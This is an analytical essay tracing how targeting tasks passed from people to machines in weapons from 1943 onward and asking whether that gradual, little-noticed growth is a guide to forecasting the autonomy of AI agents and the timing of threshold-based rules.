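# The gradual growth of autonomy in weapons as a guide to forecasting AI agency

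## What is being compared, and the argument in outline

Weapons have carried out parts of their own targeting since the Second World War, and some forecasters and scholars use that history as a guide to how artificial intelligence (AI) systems will come to act on their own. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles at close range. It was first installed in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15*. In automatic mode the gun can find an incoming missile, track it and open fire without anyone ordering the shot. Yet governments held their first talks on autonomous weapons only in May 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, observed that the worry was usually about future weapons and the general trend, and hardly ever about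 existing weapons.

A gun that fires by itself had already been in use at sea for 34 years when diplomats met to discuss weapons that might one day do the same. They may have overlooked the older machines, or they may have meant something else by "autonomous". The forecast for AI depends a good deal on which explanation is right.

### Tasks, loops and control

At its simplest, autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Automation means much the same, but many writers distinguish the two by the machine's complexity. Scharre and Horowitz, writing for the Center for a New American Security, describe the usual scale. A trip wire is automatic, a thermostat that follows programmed rules is automated, and some people reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict from reading the code. They add that the scale has no clear boundaries and that complexity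 is separate from risk. A land mine and a toaster both run on a simple switch, with no person involved once someone has set them, but the mine is more worrying because of the task it performs. They recommend asking which of a weapon's tasks a person does and which the machine does.

The tasks that matter most for control, called critical functions, are identifying, tracking, prioritising, selecting and engaging a target. An air defence system, which uses radar, a command computer and a launcher to shoot down aircraft or missiles, involves all of them. The radar detects an object, and the computer works out whether it is a missile or an airliner, tracks it and ranks it against other threats. Then a person or the computer selects it as the target, and the launcher fires. Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* explains that these functions are critical because, once human supervision is removed,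 they are the core of the chain of steps that ends in an attack. The National Defense University's *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* puts remotely piloted drones in a separate class because the distant operator still makes the decisions, even if the aircraft steadies itself or follows a target automatically.

Military people describe a weapon's autonomy by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each engagement, while a person on the loop supervises a machine that acts unless stopped. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences with a person on the loop. These defences are used because rockets arrive faster than anyone can approve the shots against them. That speed also means a supervisor may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot, though still able to prevent the next one. When people are out of the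 loop, nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz's example is a loitering munition, which flies over an area and then dives on a target. A person picks the target for some of these weapons, but Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radars by itself, and the crew that launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

Targeting software fits this scheme badly. It merges sensor data and proposes, ranks or assigns targets, but is not itself a munition. Such a program may identify and prioritise targets for a whole army while a person still approves every strike, so the person remains in the loop even though a machine does much of the work.

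Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, told Conn (2016), for *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, that the phrase "in the loop" may get in the way of thinking about what is wrong with autonomous systems. People will always decide to use a weapon, so in some sense a person is always in a loop, which makes the difficulties easy to miss. In 2013, Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, had proposed another standard, meaningful human control, which means that people should keep substantive and not just formal control over the use of force. Roff and Richard Moyes later listed what that would require, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user and the ability to intervene in time. An officer who approves a target every few seconds, from a list she cannot check, is in the loop but probably does not have meaningful control.

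### What "select" means

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon start from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that sets American policy. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, drops the word "human". The meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed. Both versions include weapons that a supervisor can override, so the Phalanx qualifies. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the definition covers both futuristic machines and mundane ones that have existed for decades.

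Under the American scheme, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator who orders an attack on a particular formation of tanks has selected a target, but one who orders an attack on any tank of a certain model has not, and a weapon that finds such a tank itself is autonomous. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the intended target is in view when the sensor switches on. The classification therefore depends on how the missile is fired as well as how it is built.

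Roff told Conn that nobody really knows what "select" means here, and asked whether the right word was "detect". A torpedo that registers the noise of a ship's propeller has detected the ship, but whether it has selected the ship depends on what the crew had already decided. The department's glossaries support her point. The 2012 glossary defined target selection as the *determination* that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. The 2023 glossary defined it as the *identification* of a target for engagement, which is closer to recognising something. But the 2023 text also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets, so the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons now depends on the words "for engagement".

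Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. Wyatt describes the definition China proposed in 2018, under which a lethal autonomous weapon operates without human intervention for its entire task and cannot be switched off. That excludes the Phalanx, which the American definition includes. In 2011, the British defence ministry reserved the term for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon of the time was close to doing. Tan wrote in July 2026, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that there was still no agreement on what the words mean.

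### Capability, permission, use and recognition

"Autonomy is growing" can mean at least four things, which need not happen together. Capability is what a machine can do. Permission is what it may do under law, policy or its owner's orders. Use is how widely people rely on it to do a task. Recognition is whether outsiders notice. For example, a ship may carry a gun that can fire by itself, but whose captain permits only manual mode. A navy may also use hundreds of such guns in automatic mode without the public hearing of it.

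American policy on autonomous weapons shows how permission can change suddenly while capability grows gradually. Under the Defense Department's 2012 directive, most autonomous weapons needed the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they reached the troops. Supervised weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles were exempt, provided they did not select people as targets. On 25 January 2023 the department extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend *uncrewed* vehicles and vessels against equipment such as missiles or other drones. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The change in permission was still a matter of degree, since senior officials could already have approved such a weapon under the old rules. It did not make any robot more capable. Engineers continued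 to improve sensors and target recognition gradually, as they had for decades, and use could grow only as fast as the armed services bought and fielded the weapons.

What the rules permit can change again just as quickly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order to update the directive again. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, dated the order to 5 June and asked the Secretary of Defense what would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding or cut testing short.

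Even people whose job is to know American policy have been slow to recognise what it permits. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American rule that a human must be in the loop, though no such rule exists. The directive, which Horowitz had the task of updating, calls more loosely for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A year later, NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

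Definitions also affect whether people recognise that autonomous weapons have arrived. Scharre and Horowitz counted 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences, yet wrote in the same paper that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today". They thought that a definition broad enough to include large numbers of existing weapons would miss what was new about future ones. That is a reasonable way to frame a debate about the future, but under their narrower definition a weapon can enter service and spread to dozens of countries without counting as the arrival of autonomous weapons.

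### Reference classes and forecasts of AI agency

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new case to give a starting estimate for it. Suppose a town wants to build a school. The architect adds up the concrete, labour and fittings and estimates 10 million pounds. The treasurer looks up the last thirty schools built in the region, finds that the typical one cost 30 per cent more than its first estimate, and budgets 13 million before considering anything special about this school. Those thirty schools are the reference class, and their final costs include the effects of problems that nobody thought to list, such as bad soil or a bankrupt contractor. The method's main weakness is that the estimate depends on which class is chosen. If the new school will have a swimming pool, leisure centres may be a better guide, and they may have overrun by twice as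 much.

The new case in these forecasts is the AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. For example, someone might ask an agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent reads the files, tries a change, runs the tests, tries another change and returns a working program, without a person choosing the steps in between.

A forecast of AI agency can be about any of the four kinds of growth: how long and difficult a job agents will be able to finish, what their owners will let them do without asking, how much of the world's work they will do, or whether anyone outside the industry will notice the change. These can grow separately for agents, much as they do for weapons. A company that lets its coding agent run commands without approval gives it more permission in an afternoon, without changing the model. A forecast can also concern the shape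 of the growth, which is what forecasters hope to learn from weapons. Two people may agree that agents will run large projects alone by a given year and still disagree about whether that will come as a jump that everyone sees or through a long run of small, unremarkable steps.

### The argument, step by step

1. Autonomy in weapons grew by increments. Histories of particular weapons bear on this, because they date the point at which each targeting task passed to a machine. Coded datasets, in which a researcher marks many weapons for the presence or absence of each function, can show whether the famous cases were typical. Conn describes one that Roff compiled, with 284 weapon systems in it.

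2. Few people noticed. The evidence here is what diplomats, officers and campaigners said at the time, and how well the people who made predictions about autonomous weapons did. Accident inquiries and experiments on human supervision bear on a narrower version of the claim, namely whether even the person at the console noticed how much the machine was deciding. Observation of current wars tests whether outsiders can tell at all when a weapon has picked its own target.

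3. AI agents resemble weapons in the relevant ways. Measurements of how agents' autonomy has grown supply one side of the comparison and the weapons record supplies the other. No measurement settles which resemblances are the relevant ones, though, and a person could accept the whole history of weapons and get off the argument here.

4. So the autonomy of AI agents will probably also arrive unnoticed. This is an inference by analogy and has only as much force as the resemblance gives it. Measurements of agents already at work provide an early check, because some of the autonomy in question has arrived.

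5. So rules that wait for a threshold will come late. A threshold rule is one whose duties begin only when a system reaches a stated level of capability, autonomy or computing power. The alternative is a present-capability rule, which sets duties for systems already in use, whatever level they have reached. If nobody notices the crossing, or if people keep moving the line so that existing systems fall short of it, the duties under a threshold rule begin after the thing they were meant to govern is already common. The evidence is how rules of both kinds have fared, first for weapons and more recently for AI.

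## How targeting tasks passed from people to machines, 1943 to 2015

### Steering, tracking and aiming

Steering into the target, the last targeting task in the sequence, was the first that machines took over on a large scale. In May 1943 Allied aircraft began dropping a torpedo called Fido on German submarines in the Atlantic. Its underwater microphones picked up the submarine's noise, and the torpedo turned towards it. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, counts Fido as the first mass-produced American weapon to do part of an engagement by itself.

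Germany's Wren torpedo used the same idea against ships. A submarine crew found an enemy ship, aimed and fired. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones and steered towards the sound of the propeller. As Scharre and Horowitz point out, nobody fired a Wren into empty sea hoping it would find a target, because that would have wasted it. The crew still chose the target, as with an unguided torpedo, and the homing system corrected their aim.

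Tracking was the next task to pass to machines. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, headquarters staff filtered and plotted radar reports by hand before passing them to the fighter squadrons. The American military decided to automate this work because of kamikaze raids in 1945 and, later, the fear of atomic bombers. Its SAGE network began operating in the late 1950s. It combined reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States, turned them into tracks and showed operators which defences were close enough to intercept. At first the operators gave every order. Later, according to Work, SAGE could send updates to the firing units with no person in between.

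Homing had also spread to air combat by 1958, when the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile, was first used in battle. In modern long-range air combat, the pilot may never see the other aircraft, even on a screen. A computer picks out possible targets from radar data, and the pilot decides whether to attack based on the aircraft's altitude, speed and response to an electronic identity check. The pilot still makes the choice, but relies on machines for nearly all the information about the target.

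### The Eilat and the close-in guns

Until the late 1970s, a person normally still ordered the gun or missile to fire. That changed because of fast, low-flying missiles that even small countries could afford. On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes a panic among the world's navies, whose air defences dealt with piloted aircraft and were poorly suited to stopping a small missile flying in low over the sea.

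The sinking of the Eilat gets most of the credit for the ship defences that followed, and probably a little too much. The U.S. Navy had first tested a short-range missile defence at sea in February 1967, eight months before the sinking, and the attack made that existing work urgent. General Dynamics adapted an army anti-aircraft gun into the Phalanx and put a prototype on a ship in 1973. The navy ran full trials in 1977, production started in 1978, and the first production guns went to sea in 1980, thirteen years after the sinking. Other countries were doing similar work. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) dates France's Crotale, a short-range missile system, to 1978 and the Soviet AK-630M gun to 1979.

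The aiming technology was older still. The Mark 56, a wartime American gun-control system, had already used radar and a computer against aircraft. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) calls it the first automatic air defence system and argues that the operating principle has stayed the same while radars and computers have improved. The Phalanx was new mainly because it combined so many functions in one mount. A U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet lists search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing, kill assessment and ceasing fire, which were usually handled by separate systems.

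The crew loads the gun and sets it to automatic. When the search radar picks up an object at ten nautical miles, the software begins to track it and checks whether it is coming closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. The software ignores any object that fails one of these tests. If the object passes, a second radar locks on to it at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two. The radar tracks both the missile and the stream of bullets, and the mount adjusts its aim to bring them together. The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. It then turns to the next threat, and can handle up to six at a time.

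A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers those ten miles in about a minute and the last two in about twelve seconds. The crew can adjust the speed limits beforehand, but in that minute they can do little except switch the gun off. The gun does not check for the coded signal that friendly aircraft send, so only the three tests and the crew's attention protect a friendly pilot who flies straight at the ship.

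Later upgrades widened the gun's range of targets and helped operators supervise it. The Block 1B version, which went to sea in 1999, added an infrared sensor so that the gun could engage small boats and slow aircraft. It also added control stations that let operators identify a target by eye before the gun engages, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by RTX, the gun's current maker.

### Aegis, Patriot and the two firing modes

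In the 1980s the U.S. Navy introduced Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, and the Army introduced Patriot, a land-based missile battery. Both defend a much larger area than the Phalanx, a simpler close-in gun. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the U.S. Navy, notes that work on Aegis began before work on the Phalanx, but that ships carried the Phalanx before Aegis was fully operational.

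Air defence systems of this kind generally have a manual and an automatic mode. Suppose a battery's radar picks up an airliner and two incoming missiles.

1. Detection. The radar sends out radio signals and receives the echoes. The computer works out where each object is, how fast it is moving and in which direction. This step is the same in both modes.

2. Threat assessment. The computer compares each object's speed and path with criteria that people have set. It also has the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which it uses to mark out zones where firing is safe, and the airliner should drop out here. Many missile defences send a coded radio query as well. The right answer identifies a friend, but silence does not prove that the object is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transmitter. In manual mode the operators also consult their rules of engagement,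 the orders that say when they may use force. In automatic mode they have to build those rules into the settings in advance.

3. Prioritisation. The computer ranks the two missiles, usually by which is the more immediate danger. Israel's Iron Dome estimates where a rocket will land and may advise letting it fall if nothing important is there.

4. Launch. In manual mode nothing leaves the launcher until an operator approves, and some systems give the operator several points at which to step in. In automatic mode the system launches as soon as an object meets the criteria. The operator watches and can abort.

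Most of the work is therefore automatic in either mode, and the switch mainly decides who authorises the launch. Bode and Watts argue that even this difference can disappear. Many close-in systems need only about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it, so the operator has just a brief chance to say no. This argument is convincing for a gun that defends one ship against a missile skimming the waves, but weaker for a long-range battery. Six seconds is how fast the machine can react, and a crew that spots a bomber 150 kilometres away may have minutes to decide.

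How much people do depends on the target as well as the system. John Hawley of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, whom Bode and Watts quote on Patriot, considers intercepting a ballistic missile too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly. Crews can keep Patriot under closer control when the target is an aircraft. Both Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, as Work stresses, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

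Crews on Aegis ships exercise much of their judgement before the voyage. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that they set the criteria for the automatic mode, which it calls Auto-Special, before they deploy. A ship bound for the crowded Persian Gulf gets different settings from one that will patrol the open Pacific. Crews work hard on the settings because they may be too slow to interrupt a shot in automatic mode. The essay calls this "human-starts-the-loop". It is an opinion piece in favour of autonomous weapons, and the phrase makes a good deal of delegation sound like control, but it does describe how the crew's decisions have moved to before deployment.

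### Weapons that search for their own targets

Close-in guns wait for something to attack them. Around the same time, engineers were building weapons that picked a target without any supervisor watching.

CAPTOR, a mine the U.S. Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo inside a capsule anchored to the deep ocean floor. Its sonar listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. In a war, the capsule would release the torpedo when it detected a Soviet submarine, and the torpedo would home in on it. People chose where to place the mine and activated it, but had no part in the attack after that. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because there are no civilians in the deep ocean and the crews of friendly submarines would know where the mines were.

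The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile came into service in the early 1980s. A crew fired it at an enemy ship whose position they knew roughly, but a ship sailing at 30 knots could move 15 nautical miles in half an hour. If the missile reached the end of its planned flight and found nothing, it flew a search pattern over the area that the ship could have reached.

Israel's Harpy, one of a first generation of loitering munitions from the late 1980s and early 1990s, went further. In its 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel had destroyed enemy air defences with decoy drones and radar-homing missiles, and the Harpy put this idea into a single aircraft. The crew programs an area and a route, and the Harpy starts searching for radars when it arrives. Loitering munitions of this type can be programmed to prefer certain targets and to move on to a second choice if they cannot find the first.

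The Harpy differed from earlier weapons mostly in its endurance. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, has a range of 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. A pilot has to know where the enemy radar is before firing, or the missile will run out of fuel without hitting anything. The Harpy flies at 185 kilometres an hour, has a range of 500 kilometres and can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, which is long enough to search for a radar. That endurance is why the choice of target passed to the machine, since a loitering munition's sensor and software need not be any more advanced than a homing missile's.

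Some later weapons fell between those that home on a chosen target and those that hunt across a region. The CBU-105, an American bomb from 1999, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles that a person has picked. Each munition finds its own vehicle, and the bomb can cover up to 15 acres. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile searches an area for armoured vehicles and reportedly uses radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. The operator chooses the area and has to consider whether civilians or friendly troops are in it, but can instead guide the missile with a laser. Norway's Naval Strike Missile identifies a ship's class by comparing its infrared image with a library of models. Its manufacturer, which has an interest in saying so, puts the chance of hitting a civilian ship by mistake at close to zero.

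### Guns that watch for people

The sentry guns that South Korea and Israel developed between 2006 and 2010 watch for people, whereas all the weapons described above attack machines. Samsung's SGR-A1, Rafael's Sentry Tech and DODAAM's Super aEgis II are gun turrets that use ordinary and infrared cameras to detect intruders, mainly by heat and movement. The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock on to a person three kilometres away in daylight. None of them can distinguish a soldier from a civilian, though the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise someone with raised hands as surrendering.

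Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the SGR-A1 and the Sentry Tech only alert an operator, who talks to the intruder over a loudspeaker and decides whether to shoot. Accounts of the SGR-A1 differ, and Scharre and Horowitz found some that said it had an automatic firing mode. The Super aEgis II certainly had one. DODAAM designed it to go through the whole sequence without an operator, including a spoken warning. Potential buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator has to type a password before the gun can fire. According to DODAAM, every customer uses that mode.

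### Why militaries handed tasks over

Most defensive systems were automated because people react too slowly. The clearest example is active protection, in which a tank detects an incoming rocket and fires at it. The Soviet Union introduced the first such system, Drozd, around 1978. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. No crew could approve a shot in that time, so designers did not require approval. Drozd's crew still had to turn the turret towards the danger, because the system covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret.

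The number of targets matters as well as speed, because an operator who could deal with one missile may be helpless against twenty. Work says Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes to cope with raids too large for people to handle. Russia's S-400, which entered service in 2007, can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage 36 at once.

The Harpy chooses its own targets because it flies far from its operators and radio links are fragile. Speed is not the reason, since the Harpy may circle for hours. A remotely piloted weapon needs a connection that the enemy can jam, and jamming is most likely close to enemy air defences, where the weapon needs the connection most. A weapon that chooses its own target does not need that connection. The same reasoning applies to a mine on the ocean floor, where communication is difficult even in peacetime.

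Saving on crews is the weakest of the usual explanations for why targeting passed to machines. Automation can greatly reduce staffing. One study that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite found that keeping one surveillance drone continuously in the air took 30 pilots, sensor operators and mission controllers, plus 80 people to manage and process the data. The U.S. Air Force estimated that letting one pilot control several drones could cut personnel by half or more. But those savings come from automating flight and image analysis, and neither requires a machine to choose what to attack. The SGR-A1, a robotic sentry, reportedly needed at least two people to run it.

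These reasons also help explain where automation arrived first. Software that recognises targets has existed since the 1970s, but it works much less well in cluttered surroundings. The sea and the sky are relatively empty, and a missile looks like little else on radar. The Phalanx gun is allowed to fire at small boats from a ship, but the land version is allowed to engage only objects in the air, apparently because a wrong shot on land is more likely to hit a bystander.

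### Cancelled programmes and unused modes

The history so far is biased toward weapons that entered service, because they are easier to find than weapons that did not. Several countries built and then abandoned machines that could choose their own targets.

The best-known case is the American LOCAAS, a small loitering munition. In the 1991 Gulf War, mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid had proved hard to find. The LOCAAS could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, and the programme ended in 2007. Work says leaders worried that it would attack the wrong target, especially in longer searches over larger areas. A radio link would have let an operator intervene, but would have raised the price and given the enemy something to attack.

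Work has a stake in this account. As deputy secretary of defense he championed military autonomy, and he presents the LOCAAS as evidence that the American military can be trusted with it. He also explains the decision with wording from the 2012 directive, which appeared five years after the programme ended. But Boulanin and Verbruggen, who have no such stake, reach a similar view. They cite technical problems and cost, but also name controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason for dropping the LOCAAS and three similar projects (Germany's Taifun, Britain's BLADE and another American system). The U.S. Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

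The anti-ship Tomahawk is a less certain example. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s without having used it in combat. By then the Soviet fleet it was meant to sink had mostly stopped being a threat, which alone could explain the withdrawal.

After Germany, Britain and the United States chose restraint and dropped out, Israel dominated the market for this type of weapon and sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. Countries also differed in how cautious they were about active protection for tanks. The United States had pioneered it, but as of 2017 had never fielded a system, partly out of concern for nearby civilians and friendly troops. Russia and Israel had both used theirs in combat.

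Crews also leave automatic modes off. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, which the navy had bought to stop such missiles, was on standby and never fired. Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending their own ship against cruise missiles. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, can attack on its own or under an operator's control. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in control when it used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016. A list of what weapons can do in automatic mode therefore overstates how much autonomy they have had in practice. It is hard to say by how much, because armed forces seldom publish which mode they use.

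### Steps and jumps

| System | Date | Task that passed to the machine | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fido and Wren torpedoes | From 1943 | Steering into the target | Found the target, aimed and fired |
| SAGE | Late 1950s | Combining radar reports and matching defences to targets | Ordered the interception |
| Sidewinder missile | 1958 | Steering towards heat in the air | Chose the aircraft and fired |
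| Phalanx and similar systems | 1978–1980 | The whole sequence from detection to ceasing fire | Switched on automatic mode, set limits, supervised |
| CAPTOR mine | 1979 | Detecting and attacking a submarine | Placed and activated the mine |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Early 1980s | Searching for a ship that had moved | Located the ship roughly and fired |
| Aegis and Patriot | 1980s | Ranking threats and, in automatic mode, launching | Chose the mode, set criteria, could abort |
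| Harpy | About 1990 | Choosing which radar to attack | Chose the area and launched |
| CBU-105 bomb | 1999 | Dividing up the vehicles in a group | Picked the group |
| Dual-Mode Brimstone | 2000s | Finding a vehicle of a set type | Chose the area and launched |
| Sentry guns | 2006–2010 | Detecting and tracking people | Approved each shot |

The rows for the close-in guns, CAPTOR and the Harpy look like jumps. With the guns, people stopped ordering each shot. With CAPTOR and the Harpy, they also stopped watching, and the Harpy extended this autonomy from defence and minefields to attack. The other rows look like smaller steps. The torpedoes are the hardest to classify because a weapon that steered itself was new in 1943, but people still made every decision about whom to attack.

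Even the three jumps were small engineering steps. The Phalanx joined a radar to an existing gun, CAPTOR put a torpedo in a mine, and the Harpy stayed in the air longer than a missile. The components improved steadily throughout the period, but most of the change in what was left for people to decide came within about a dozen years.

After that, the transfer of targeting tasks to machines nearly stopped. Sensors and computers improved enormously between 1990 and 2015, yet no weapon in the table took over a larger share of the decision than the Harpy had, and several newer designs returned some of it to people. Designers gave the Harop a mode with an operator in control, the Phalanx a screen for checking targets by eye, and the Super aEgis II a password. A forecaster in 1990 who extended the trend of the previous dozen years would have expected machines to be choosing many of the targets in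 war by 2015. That year, Scharre and Horowitz could find only the Harpy among loitering munitions in service that chose their own targets.

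## What the datasets show, and how to measure a jump

The Phalanx and the Harpy are well known because each gave a machine an unusually large part in targeting. A history of such weapons may exaggerate how abruptly autonomy grew, since few people write about a weapon that automated one small task. It may also miss sudden changes among little-known weapons. Several researchers have tried to avoid both errors by recording the same facts about many weapons, including obscure ones.

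### Roff's 284 weapons

Conn reports that participants in the United Nations talks usually mentioned only two or three weapons already in service, such as the Harpy and an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to know what else armed forces had, and Heather Roff compiled her dataset from public sources to find out.

She studied weapons from the top five arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany), limited to those made by each country's main manufacturers and used by its own forces. She coded each weapon as having or lacking each of about 20 capacities, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. She then grouped the capacities into three indices: self-mobility (moving without help), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating).

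Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. Homing was the first targeting technology, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, which fits the history of torpedoes and heat-seeking missiles. The newer trend was towards better communication and target identification, and had less to do with hardware. Roff also forecast that armed forces would want weapons that could learn and change their plans after launch, which hardly any weapon in the dataset could do.

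Yes-or-no coding hides improvements within a capacity. The Sidewinder of 1958 and a modern missile that compares a ship's infrared image with a library both get a yes for homing, despite sixty years of improvement between them. A weapon also gets a yes for a capacity that its crews never use.

The choice of weapons matters more. Roff included only weapons in service, which ruled out the American LOCAAS, which the Pentagon cancelled, and the CAPTOR mine, which had no remaining users by 2017. The Israeli-made Harpy is also missing because Israel was not among the five exporters. CAPTOR and the Harpy are two of the clearest jumps in the history of targeting, so a smooth trend among the remaining weapons would be weak evidence that the whole history was smooth.

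All of this is now hard to check. *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control*, Article 36's web page about its joint project with Roff, directed readers to the database on Arizona State University's website. Bode and Watts looked for the database and found that it was gone by 2021. They give the number of capacities as 18, while Conn gives about 20, and a reader without the data cannot tell which is right.

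### SIPRI's 381 systems

Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset, compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers 12 countries, among them Israel and South Korea. It includes systems still in development and 11 that had been cancelled. It leaves out guided munitions such as torpedoes and cruise missiles, because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. As a result, it contains none of the many missiles in Roff's dataset, but it does include the Harpy, which Roff's omits.

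In April 2017 the dataset held 381 military systems, of which 175 were armed. Some form of autonomous targeting appeared in 154:

- 50 helped a human operator find or track targets, and the operator decided whether to fire.
- 31 did the same, but the researchers could not establish whether they could also fire by themselves.
- 49 could engage a target without a person's direct involvement.
- 24 were unarmed, apart from one whose status was unclear, and passed targets to other weapons or to commanders.

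If the weapons in all 31 unclear cases could fire by themselves, the total would rise from 49 to 80.

The appendix lists the 49 by name. Most are defensive: 19 air defence systems and 17 active protection systems for vehicles. The rest are three sentry guns, nine loitering munitions and an experimental British combat drone. Five of the nine loitering munitions were cancelled, and the other four are all Israeli. Weapons that search for a target and attack it by themselves were therefore rare in 2017, and one country made nearly all of them, as the famous cases suggest.

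The appendix also gives dates for 31 of the 36 shields, which allows a rough count of new models by decade.

| Period | Air defence systems | Active protection systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 4 | 1 |
| 1980s | 4 | 1 |
| 1990s | 0 | 3 |
| 2000s | 5 | 4 |
| 2010–2017 | 4 | 5 |

Counted by decade, the systems on the list seem to appear slowly and steadily, with a pause in the 1990s. The start looks much more sudden by year, with no systems before 1976 and then six from five countries between 1976 and 1980. But the list leaves out two older systems that the same study calls automatic, the wartime Mark 56 and the Soviet S-75, which dates from 1957 and was still in use. Whether the late 1970s were a beginning or a continuation depends on the difference between "automatic" and "autonomous", which the study calls contentious.

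Counts of countries have the same weakness. Two years after Scharre and Horowitz counted 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences, Boulanin and Verbruggen found at least 89 with automatic air defence. Most of the increase must come from a wider definition, since Boulanin and Verbruggen's map also includes semi-automatic systems. Plotting the two figures on one graph would therefore exaggerate how fast the technology spread.

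The researchers tried to find three independent sources for each system and rated their confidence in the result. The sources included company websites, newspapers and YouTube videos. Some dates are vague or missing. The Harpy's is "1994 or earlier", and the Super aEgis II sentry gun has none. The appendix and the main text also disagree at least once. The appendix lists all three sentry guns under autonomous engagement, but the main text says an operator decides whether two of them should shoot.

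### Bode and Watts's two catalogues

A dataset that gives each weapon one date cannot show how the weapon changed afterwards. SIPRI's list puts the Patriot missile battery under 1984, though the Army has changed its software many times since. Bode and Watts therefore described 28 air defence systems in prose instead of coding them, and followed each one through its upgrades. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly each system can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once. They treated both numbers as rough signs of how much opportunity an operator has to think.

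Bode and Watts concluded that in area defence systems, the longer-range kind such as Patriot, machines had generally taken over decisions "in strides rather than in giant leaps". These make up 11 of the 28 systems, and they say that public information about them is patchier than for close-in guns. Their account of the close-in guns is closer to one leap followed by a long series of improvements. Three of these guns entered service between 1978 and 1980, and their modern variants, with what Bode and Watts call fully automatic tracking and targeting, are still in use.

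Not all the improvements reduced the operator's role. New algorithms let the Dutch Goalkeeper gun detect targets and switch between them faster, which leaves less time for anyone to object. But France's Crotale gained an infrared camera that, according to its maker, lets operators see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

Bode and Watts argue that the overall effect was to reduce human control over some targeting decisions. The two numbers they collected support this only indirectly, because they measure a system's speed, and a fast system can still wait for approval. A better measure would be how many targets a system may engage before a person has to act again. Bode and Watts credit the lawyer Maya Brehm with raising this concern, but their catalogue has no figures for it.

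The researchers acknowledge the limits of their sources. Many capabilities are secret, and much of the public information comes from manufacturers, who may overstate autonomy to buyers and understate it to the press. The term "autonomous" is also ambiguous, since it sometimes just means that a launcher can work without the rest of its network. Defence ministries seldom announce failed tests, and rules of engagement are opaque and keep changing. The sample is not random. The researchers chose some systems, such as the Russian-made Buk and Tor, because those systems had shot down airliners, and dropped Russia's A-135 because they could find almost nothing about its automation. They ask readers to treat the entries as indicative.

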